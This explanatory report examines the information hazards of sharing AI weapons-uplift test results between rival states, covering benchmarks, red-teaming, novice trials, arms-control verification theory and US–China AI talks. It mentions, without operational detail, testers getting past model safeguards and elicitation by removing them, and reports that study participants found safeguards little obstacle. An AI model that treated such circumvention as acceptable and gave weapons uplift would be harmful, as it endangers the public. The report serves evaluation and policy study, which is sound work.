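# Information hazards of sharing AI weapons-uplift test results with rival states

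## AI weapons-uplift tests and why a state might have to show them to a rival

A weapons-uplift test measures how much an AI model helps people with tasks relevant to making or using biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or to carrying out cyberattacks. "Uplift" is how much better a person does with the model than with other resources, such as an internet search. AI companies run these tests on their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and so do some governments and independent research groups.

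Two rival states might agree that neither will let its AI models help anyone build weapons. Each would then want evidence that the other was keeping its word, most obviously the results of weapons-uplift tests. But a serious test draws on knowledge of how people make weapons, and its results can show which threats a state fears and how capable its best models are. Sharing the results therefore carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information need not be secret, and the person who spreads it may mean well.

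### How the tests work

The cheapest kind of test is a question benchmark, in which testers give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers against a key. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical troubleshooting in virology. The leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions within their own specialties, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Testers can rerun a benchmark on every new model within hours. But a benchmark score measures how the model performs alone, and a person using the same model may get much less out of it, or more.

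In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, questioning the model freely, following up on promising answers and trying to get past its safeguards. This lets them find failures that benchmark questions would miss. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red-teaming for proving that a dangerous ability exists. They argue that it cannot establish on its own whether a model would help non-experts in general, because there is no baseline to compare with.

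Researchers establish a baseline with a human trial, in which they give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how the two groups perform on the same tasks. Early trials were small. In one that Gupta and colleagues describe, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models dated from the summer of 2023.

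Gupta's team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a larger trial across all four CBRN domains. Participants with a little technical training wrote attack plans for supplied scenarios. One group planned without the model, another planned with it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Expert-quality advice from a model therefore does not guarantee that its users will do measurably better than people with a search engine.

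### A trial with novices

Zhang's study, which appeared in February 2026, shows in more detail what such a trial involves. The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They gave them "dual-use" tasks, which serve both legitimate science and its misuse. The participants did all the work on computers.

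Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy or political science. They answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one each, and worked on each task either entirely with AI or entirely without it. There were eight sets of tasks in all, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

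Participants without AI could search the web but had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's results. The others could use several leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could check one model's answers against another's.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16×" more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two conditions.

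On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison.

AI gave no clear advantage on one set of tasks, a long virology problem. Participants with AI averaged 0.534 and those without it 0.582, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper on the subject, and they suspect this spared participants the work of finding the right literature. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Even so, the case illustrates that measured uplift depends on what the comparison group has available, so anyone reading a figure from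 another country's laboratory would need to know what that group had.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI averaged 25.3%. A determined user who was better at prompting could presumably have got more help than these participants did. Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication that they had difficulty getting past them.

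These results do not measure how much easier it has become to make a weapon. Nobody in the study handled a pathogen, and the researchers leave open whether the gains carry over to laboratory work. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether their own paper might create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard, information that could do harm by pointing people to a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. News that a beginner can now get expert-level help with hazardous biology from a chatbot could reach someone who had never thought to try. The team published anyway because they believed concealment would make it harder for governments and developers to prepare. They gave aggregate results and withheld anything that could serve as instructions.

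### What a test leaves behind

A published score is a small part of what a weapons-uplift test produces. The table ranks a typical test's records from most to least sensitive, based on how directly each could help someone who wants a weapon.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | A description of who might do harm, by what route and with what resources |
| 2. Items | The questions and tasks |
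| 3. Answer key and rubric | The right answers, and the standards by which experts grade longer work |
| 4. Model outputs | Everything the model wrote in response, and in a human trial the work that participants produced with it |
| 5. Elicitation method | The means by which testers drew out the model's full ability, such as extra tools, further training or the removal of safeguards |
| 6. Item scores | The model's result on each question |
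| 7. Total score | One figure for the whole test |
| 8. Verdict | A risk level, or a pass or fail |

The top four rows make up the test material. The threat model comes first because it connects the rest. Without it, a reader may not see why a single question matters or where it fits. In the Amazon trial, the threat model included profiles of imagined attackers, with their histories and motives, and a chain of steps for each type of weapon, from acquiring resources to carrying out an attack. A question without its answer at least shows what the test's designers thought an attacker would need to know, and including the answer teaches the reader that knowledge.

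The place of model outputs in the ranking is only a rule of thumb, because they vary so much. Many are wrong or trivial, but the Amazon trial produced a collection of attack plans, and experts graded each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The best of those plans, with their grades, could well be more dangerous than any list of questions.

From the fifth row down, the records contain less and less about weapons and more about the model. The elicitation method is hard to rank because it may include no biology or chemistry, yet it can amount to a guide to getting dangerous help from an AI system. The ranking would also depend on the reader. A terrorist group would gain most from the top rows. A rival state with its own weapons scientists might learn little from those rows and be more interested in how the testers elicited the model's abilities and where the model did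 well.

Research teams already keep some of these records apart. In Zhang's study, the people who ran the sessions could see the answers only for two benchmarks that were already public, and did not learn the results until data collection had ended. These restrictions were meant to protect the integrity of the experiment, but they also show that people can run a test without holding all of its contents.

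### Why a rival would ask

Suppose two states have agreed that their AI models will not help anyone make biological weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but nothing visible from outside shows what a model will do when someone asks it for help. Each state can test the models the other has released, but not its unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which may worry it most. For those, it has to rely on tests that the owner has run or allowed.

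The owner could disclose only the verdict that its models passed. A rival has little reason to accept that without knowing what the test covered and how hard the testers tried to make the models fail. Almost any model will pass if the benchmark is easy and the red team is half-hearted. Rivals therefore tend to ask for the scores after the verdict, and then for the questions.

A government might also share test results to support a warning. If it discovered that a new model, its own or someone else's, gives serious help with a weapon, it might want other governments to tighten their safeguards before anyone exploits the model. A rival that receives the warning could suspect an attempt to slow down its AI industry or to provoke it into disclosing what its own models can do. Supporting evidence would make the warning more credible, but the most persuasive evidence, such as an example of what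 the model produced, is also among the most sensitive.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, are discussing AI risks, though not in terms of sharing weapons-uplift test results. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time in their formal trade consultations, at a round held in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

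The American commitment has been uneven. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that in late September President Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more enthusiastic. The dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

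The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the plans for November included common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a fuller role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

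Sharing methods is a smaller step than sharing results. American and Chinese testers could discuss how to recruit novices or choose a comparison group without disclosing any scores. But elicitation is also a method, so even this exchange could touch on material that one side would prefer to keep secret.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention a dialogue round. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to a secondhand report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should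 take up next, still carried a note that the round was set for that month. It is unclear from public reports whether the round took place or what came of it. There is no publicly known arrangement for the two countries to exchange weapons-uplift results.

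## The dilemma of proving compliance without revealing secrets

A state that wants a rival to believe its AI models give no weapons uplift faces a dilemma. The argument has four steps:

1. A bare statement that the models give no uplift is worth little to a rival.
2. The statement gains weight only as the rival learns what the state tested and how hard its testers tried to make the models fail.
3. Handing over that knowledge is itself harmful.
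4. The evidence that would convince the rival is therefore the evidence that the state will not give.

Each step has exceptions, and the conclusion claims more than the other three can support.

### Objections to the argument

A bare statement of compliance can be enough when a rival can check it for itself. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without providing for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that such ships took years to build, typically in the open, so spies and the press could follow the work. A rival can also check statements about released AI models, but bare statements about unreleased models are worth little because it cannot check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss even large-scale uses of AI, such as cyberattack operations, if those uses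 were not public.

A rival might still be able to confirm that the testing was thorough without seeing the results. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could show that a developer had met agreed evaluation requirements while keeping the exact scores private. But the rival would have to know that the requirements were demanding. Unless both states trusted a third party to set the tests, they would have to agree on them beforehand, which would reveal some of their contents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from stealing the questions. It also argues that the science of evaluation probably needs substantial progress before tests can give strong guarantees between states. If so, even full disclosure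 might not convince a rival.

Disclosure does not always harm the state that makes it. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spy on their nuclear industry. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so have less reason to attack, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023).

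The risk of sharing an AI test depends largely on what it measures. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues see little danger in sharing tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, but they worry more about tests of dangerous abilities, partly because elicitation techniques can improve a rival's models (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test that measures a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability track their progress.

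Even if the first three steps were always true, the fourth would not follow. A rival needs only enough evidence to be convinced, and a state may accept some loss of secrecy in return for a valuable agreement. Whether the state can prove compliance therefore depends on how much the rival needs to see and how much the state is willing to reveal.

### When a deal is possible

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their arms when arming costs them so much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, insufficient because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn things that would be useful in a war.

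A deal therefore needs a level of access, *a*, that meets two requirements. The chance of detecting cheating, *D(a)*, must be at least *D\**, the minimum that will deter it, and the security loss, *L(a)*, must be smaller than the deal's value, *V*. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, access reaches its upper limit when the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep to the deal.

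This example applies Coe and Vaynman's calculation to invented figures, without their discounting of future gains. Suppose a deal is worth 10 units to a state that is tempted to develop a weapons-capable model in secret. An attempt costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of success, and success would leave the state 35 units better off than if the deal had simply collapsed. The expected gain is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. The state loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because the new capability then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the monitors detect it. If *D* is the chance that they detect a failed attempt, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*D*), which equals the expected gain when *D* is 50%.

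The table gives the chance of detection and the security loss at four levels of access, for a state whose tests are based on published science and for one whose tests are based on classified threat models.

| What the rival sees | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss, published science | Loss, classified threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Scores and an outline of the tests | 35% | 2 | 6 |
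| Sample questions and answers, and the elicitation method | 60% | 6 | 14 |
| All test material, and the model without safeguards | 90% | 15 | 30 |

The state that uses published science can make a deal by showing samples and its elicitation method. This gives the rival a 60% chance of catching a cheat, above the required 50%, and the state's loss of 6 is less than the deal's value of 10. The state that uses classified threat models cannot make a deal. It could disclose scores and an outline without losing more than the deal is worth, but the rival would have only a 35% chance of catching a cheat. The next level of access would cause a loss greater than the deal's value.

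Making cheating less rewarding can make a deal possible without either state revealing more. If successful cheating were worth 25 units instead of 35, the required detection chance would fall to 25%, and scores with an outline would be enough for both states. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting an advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

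All this assumes that both sides would gain from a deal. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the status quo and its rivals want to undermine it. If *V* is zero for either side, better inspections will not help. In reply to a related argument, Coe and Vaynman say that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, which leaves some room for bargaining.

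Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Likewise, a state's refusal to show its AI tests would not prove that its models had failed them. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model a state without a deal refuses monitoring to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming.

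The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This reduced the security loss while keeping the chance of detection high enough. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

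### Where AI tests fall

Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials believed at the time, so the severity is hard to predict for a new technology. Vaynman and Volpe instead rate the technology itself on two scales. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector is likely to learn about things other than compliance.

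Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies. States could usually reach some agreement when a technology was a problem on only one scale. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other technologies, so states have been willing to admit IAEA inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated in a "dead zone". These include cyber weapons and modern drones, on which states have reached no agreements.

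Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. A model that can help with weapons has much the same problem, because it may look identical to one that helps with medical research, and its owner can convert it quickly by removing safeguards.

Harmless and harmful uses of a test are no easier to tell apart than those of a model, because a developer could use the same test to confirm that a model is harmless or to help make it harmful. But some parts of a test are much less integrated than others. A set of questions about nuclear weapons has few uses and would reveal little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. Questions about cyberattacks are closer to the dead zone, since the same skills apply to almost any computer system and are also needed for defense. Elicitation methods and scores may be the most integrated of all, because they concern a general-purpose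 model that businesses, scientists and soldiers might all use. A state might therefore be able to show a rival a narrow set of questions but be unwilling to show how its best model performed on them.

The scales are more useful for identifying difficulties than for predicting treaties. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings: hard to distinguish, little integrated into the armed forces and highly integrated into civilian industry. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) attributes this partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls.

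For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. States would then have less need to inspect one another, but they could respond to a violation only after it had done its damage, which is a serious drawback if the violation is helping with a biological attack.

### Better analysis and "filterability"

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, doubted that better technology would necessarily let states verify more while intruding less. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, has extended the argument to AI. His example is an agreement by the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, but much of his reasoning applies to test results too.

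Daley points out that the AI systems that help inspectors detect violations can also draw conclusions from data that look innocuous. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. Dated verdicts from weapons-uplift tests could be used in the same way, and an unusually late verdict might suggest that a model had done something alarming. A state also has to consider what a rival could later infer from stored data with better AI systems.

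In Daley's account, fear of such inferences starts a feedback loop. A state releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification makes the first state more afraid of spying, so a better monitoring system can make agreement harder to reach.

No AI agreement exists to test this against, but the 1963 nuclear test ban talks are a partial precedent. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

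Daley proposes a design requirement he calls "filterability". A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley does not think it is enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they should not have seen. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. One possible tool is zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

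Daley concedes that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a hostile state, and that some leakage is unavoidable. Researchers have so far measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. Weapons-uplift tests pose a further difficulty. A filter could hide the questions and release only the verdict, but the rival needs to know something about the questions to judge how much to trust the verdict.

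### What the rival learns and what leaks to others

The "security loss" in these arguments includes both the harm from what the rival government learns and the harm from what reaches third parties, such as a terrorist group. Material could reach them because someone steals it from the rival, an official is careless with it or the government passes it on. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish cooperation that advances dangerous AI capabilities everywhere from cooperation that helps a rival catch up.

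A rival state has good reason to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, who might attack it too, so its promise to guard test questions carefully could be sincere. But it would benefit from using an elicitation method that improved its own models, and a promise not to use one would be very hard to check.

Rivals' shared interest in preventing leaks also has limits. Part of the danger to Saddam was that the United States would pass what it learned from inspections in Iraq to his domestic opponents. A government might likewise pass cyberattack techniques to allies who could use them against its rival.

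Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and either might try to penetrate it. In AI testing, the monitor could keep test material away from the rival government, but it would also be another place the material could leak from.

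## Weapons knowledge contained in the tests

How much a reader could learn about weapons from a test depends on which parts they see, what they already know and what kind of weapon the test covers.

### How information does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists several ways in which true information can do harm as it spreads. Four of them apply to weapons-uplift tests:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a bomb.
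- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which a capable developer may be able to work out. Merely learning that something is possible can prompt an attempt.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something that is already public.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a way of organizing work.

Attention hazards are easy to underrate. Bostrom explains that an attacker faces a "vast search task" in finding the best of countless ways to do harm. Defenders who identify their own worst weaknesses do part of that search for the attacker, and the designers of a good weapons-uplift test do much the same.

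*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they must consider such weapons useful and developed its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program.

Secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A state that gave its rival a test with some questions blacked out would show which topics it considered most dangerous.

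Lewis and colleagues argue that biological information rarely divides neatly into safe and dangerous. They suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to disclose. Disclosing any one piece matters less while many others remain unknown.

In 2013 scientists reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. Because no antitoxin was available, the journal agreed to publish their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence. But withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Keeping a test's answer key secret creates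 the same problem, because few outsiders could notice if the specialists who wrote it were wrong.

### What each part of a test could teach

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from an explicit threat model, which most benchmarks leave implicit. Ten specialists helped divide the process of making and using a bacterial weapon into nine broad categories and 27 elements, then identified 117 tasks that an attacker might have to carry out. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask during the process, which the researchers cut to 1,361.

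The team published the categories and elements, which they believed added nothing to the existing literature. They restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. A detailed threat model is close to a plan, whatever its purpose, because it puts the steps in order and includes practical matters that a biologist might overlook.

The specialists also marked each task as essential or merely helpful. A grading rubric contains similar judgments, since it gives the most credit for the steps that matter most. A reader could use the rubric to decide which steps to focus on and which to skip.

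Readers can learn from a test question about an obstacle they did not know existed. Ackerman's team discarded questions that people could easily answer without AI, because those would not measure uplift. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage of the project, in which the team collected more than 7,000 candidate test items and kept 1,010, partly based on how well they would reveal uplift. This selection makes a test more useful but probably also more hazardous, because the remaining questions cover information that is hard to find through an internet search.

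The hazard may also grow as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about the latest models, whose recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought relevant to real-world risks. Testers who replace easy questions with harder ones will collect more sensitive material, though the old questions become less sensitive if anyone can get the answers from a public model.

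A reader can learn from the answer key how to get past the obstacle, although researchers dispute how far written answers can replace hands-on skill. The protection a state gains by withholding the key depends on the question format. Several of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used require the test-taker to identify the true statements in a list of four to ten, so the correct information is already on the question sheet, mixed with errors. Ten statements allow 1,024 combinations of true and false, so a novice is unlikely to guess the right one, but an expert might not need the key. With open questions, the key contains explanations that appear nowhere else.

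Test material could also help train an AI model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into risk tiers by how much they would add to a model's dangerous abilities. It cites an experiment in which researchers further trained a biological AI model on a type of sensitive data that its developers had left out. The model became better at predicting unseen examples of that type. An answer key contains far less data, but detailed expert answers could still be useful for fine-tuning.

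### Graded outputs and failures

Model outputs become much more dangerous once experts have graded them, because the grades supply judgment that a beginner lacks. Anyone with access to a capable model without safeguards can generate as many plans as they like, but a beginner cannot tell which would work. Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are losing the ability to judge models' answers reliably.

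Human trials produce even more records. Participants in Zhang's study kept notes and, at regular intervals, recorded their best guess and how confident they were in it. The testing platform also logged their use of the models. Together, such records could show how a beginner got from a wrong answer to a right one, including what they asked the model. This is a template hazard, because another beginner could follow the same path.

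Showing a rival only the questions that a model failed would support the claim that the model gives no uplift, but it would still reveal weapons knowledge. Testers seldom write questions about routes they consider hopeless, so even a list of failures shows what specialists thought was worth trying. It also shows where an attacker would need a human expert.

The hazard also depends on how the questions fit together. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons task, so the low score would understate the danger. Similarly, a person could learn more from 20 questions and answers about a single task than from 20 scattered across the whole process. A state that agreed to show samples could reduce the hazard by drawing them from many tasks, but its rival would then be less able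 to judge how thoroughly the test covered any one task.

Some benchmark designers already release very small samples. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, makes two paired examples public and restricts access to the full set of 107 items.

### Who might receive the material

A state that once had a weapons program would probably learn the least, since it may still have the records and some of the scientists. It would gain more from questions about techniques developed since the program closed, or from evidence that AI had made a once impractical step easier. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that for states the main risks from AI may lie in industrial-scale production and new kinds of agent. A test of those abilities would therefore be more useful to an experienced state than a test of beginners' problems.

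A state without such a program could gain much more. It may have money, laboratories and trained biologists, but no experience of what tends to go wrong. A threat model and rubric could spare it years of dead ends. Even the general idea might be enough for well-prepared scientists. Learning that a major power tests for a particular danger might also persuade the government that the weapon was worth having, as the Geneva Protocol persuaded Japan.

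A terrorist group might get the material through a leak, though it would not receive it directly. Lewis and colleagues point out that sharing easily discovered information does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already. But even simple insights can be dangerous when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have found those insights on their own. Ackerman and colleagues add that less capable groups are more likely than capable ones to attempt a biological attack, and that they have more to gain from AI.

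Such groups lack more than knowledge, however. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader drew on articles in leading scientific journals when he set up the group's program. The articles gave al-Qaeda encouragement and direction, and the group built a rudimentary laboratory, but the large-scale attack it was preparing never took place.

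These differences force a state dealing with an experienced rival to choose which risk to accept when sharing test questions. The rival would learn little from questions about beginners' problems, but those would help terrorists most if they leaked. Questions about advanced techniques are less useful to terrorists and more useful to the rival.

Information can leak through carelessness as well as through spying or theft. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguish malicious people from careless ones, who may spread or act on an idea without appreciating the danger. They suggest considering whether a recipient's job rewards sharing information. A government scientist in the rival state might mean no harm and still treat a test question as an interesting research problem.

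### How other weapons differ

Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like it could build a nuclear weapon. The main obstacle is obtaining the nuclear material. A leaked test about nuclear weapons would therefore be of limited use to a small group, but it could help a state that had the material or was close to producing it. Chemical weapons are within reach of some groups, as the Aum Shinrikyo cult showed when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. But chemicals do not spread from person to person as some diseases do, which limits the harm that one leaked answer could cause.

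A cyber test may include a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Lewis and colleagues observe that a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, and the exploit can be copied for free. But it loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the patch. A state could wait until then to show a rival the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an AI industry guideline, likewise allows wider sharing of information about a model's weaknesses after its developer has patched them. Some risk remains after waiting, because some users never update their software and a method of finding flaws can remain useful after any one flaw is fixed.

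Defenses against a biological threat can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch, since a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop. Biological knowledge can also become more dangerous over time. Crawford and colleagues point out that some genetic sequences were fairly safe to publish when nobody could build an organism from a sequence, but became less safe as DNA synthesis grew cheaper. A biological test question that is safe to share today may not be safe in ten years, and a rival could still have its copy.

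### Grading how sensitive an item is

Atanda and colleagues at RAND published a method for making such judgments in October 2025. They designed it for deciding which findings to publish from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. Researchers assess a project before it begins, in its early stages and at the end. They answer four questions about how likely misuse is and four about its consequences, scoring each from 1 to 5. The likelihood scale runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and the consequ
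ence scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

The researchers average each set of scores and convert the two averages into "anchored" scores. They then look these up on a five-by-five matrix, which assigns the project to one of four risk groups:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
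| High | Proceed, but show the results only to selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, an invented test item might read, "A baker's sourdough starter stops rising after she moves to a new kitchen. Which two of these four explanations fit her notes?" It would score 1 on everything and belong in the low-risk group, even if its answer were included.

Suppose a question of the same form concerned a dangerous organism. Reviewers might give it likelihood scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3, and consequence scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If anchoring left those averages unchanged, the item would be in the intermediate group. Adding the answer and the item's place in the threat model would raise the scores, perhaps enough to move the item to a higher group.

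The method is weakest for events that are very unlikely but extremely harmful, such as a leak that leads to a pandemic. Atanda and colleagues note that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same score. For an event that would kill a million people, the first implies an expected 100 deaths and the second 10,000. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases.

A thousand questions that each seem fairly harmless could together reveal most of a threat model. Reviewers would therefore have to score the whole collection as well as each item, and score the collection separately for each likely recipient.

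Reviewers may also disagree. In an account published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, a speaker named Diggans says that reviewers of a sensitive report by Twist Bioscience and Microsoft had widely varying opinions, depending on their tolerance for risk. When authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied, the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence. If several government agencies each had to approve the release of a test, the rival might receive very little.

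For high-risk material, RAND's method relies on the "need-to-know" rule, under which people see secret material only if their task requires it, whatever their clearance. But one expert the researchers consulted warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even under that rule. The warning was about information given to government in general. A state that gave test material to a rival would have even less control over who read it next.

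## What the choice of tests reveals about biodefense priorities

A test could reveal a state's biodefense priorities to a rival even if it taught the rival nothing about weapons. Specialists have limited time, so testers have them write questions about the dangers that worry the testers or their government. A rival could infer from those questions which biological threats the state fears most and where it believes its defenses are weak.

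### How a rival would read a test

The mix of topics is the most obvious clue to a state's biodefense priorities, and a breakdown of scores by topic would reveal that mix even if the questions stayed secret. The depth of coverage on each topic may be more informative. Testers might include three general questions about a threat for completeness, but they would be unlikely to write 50 about one step of an attack unless they thought that step mattered.

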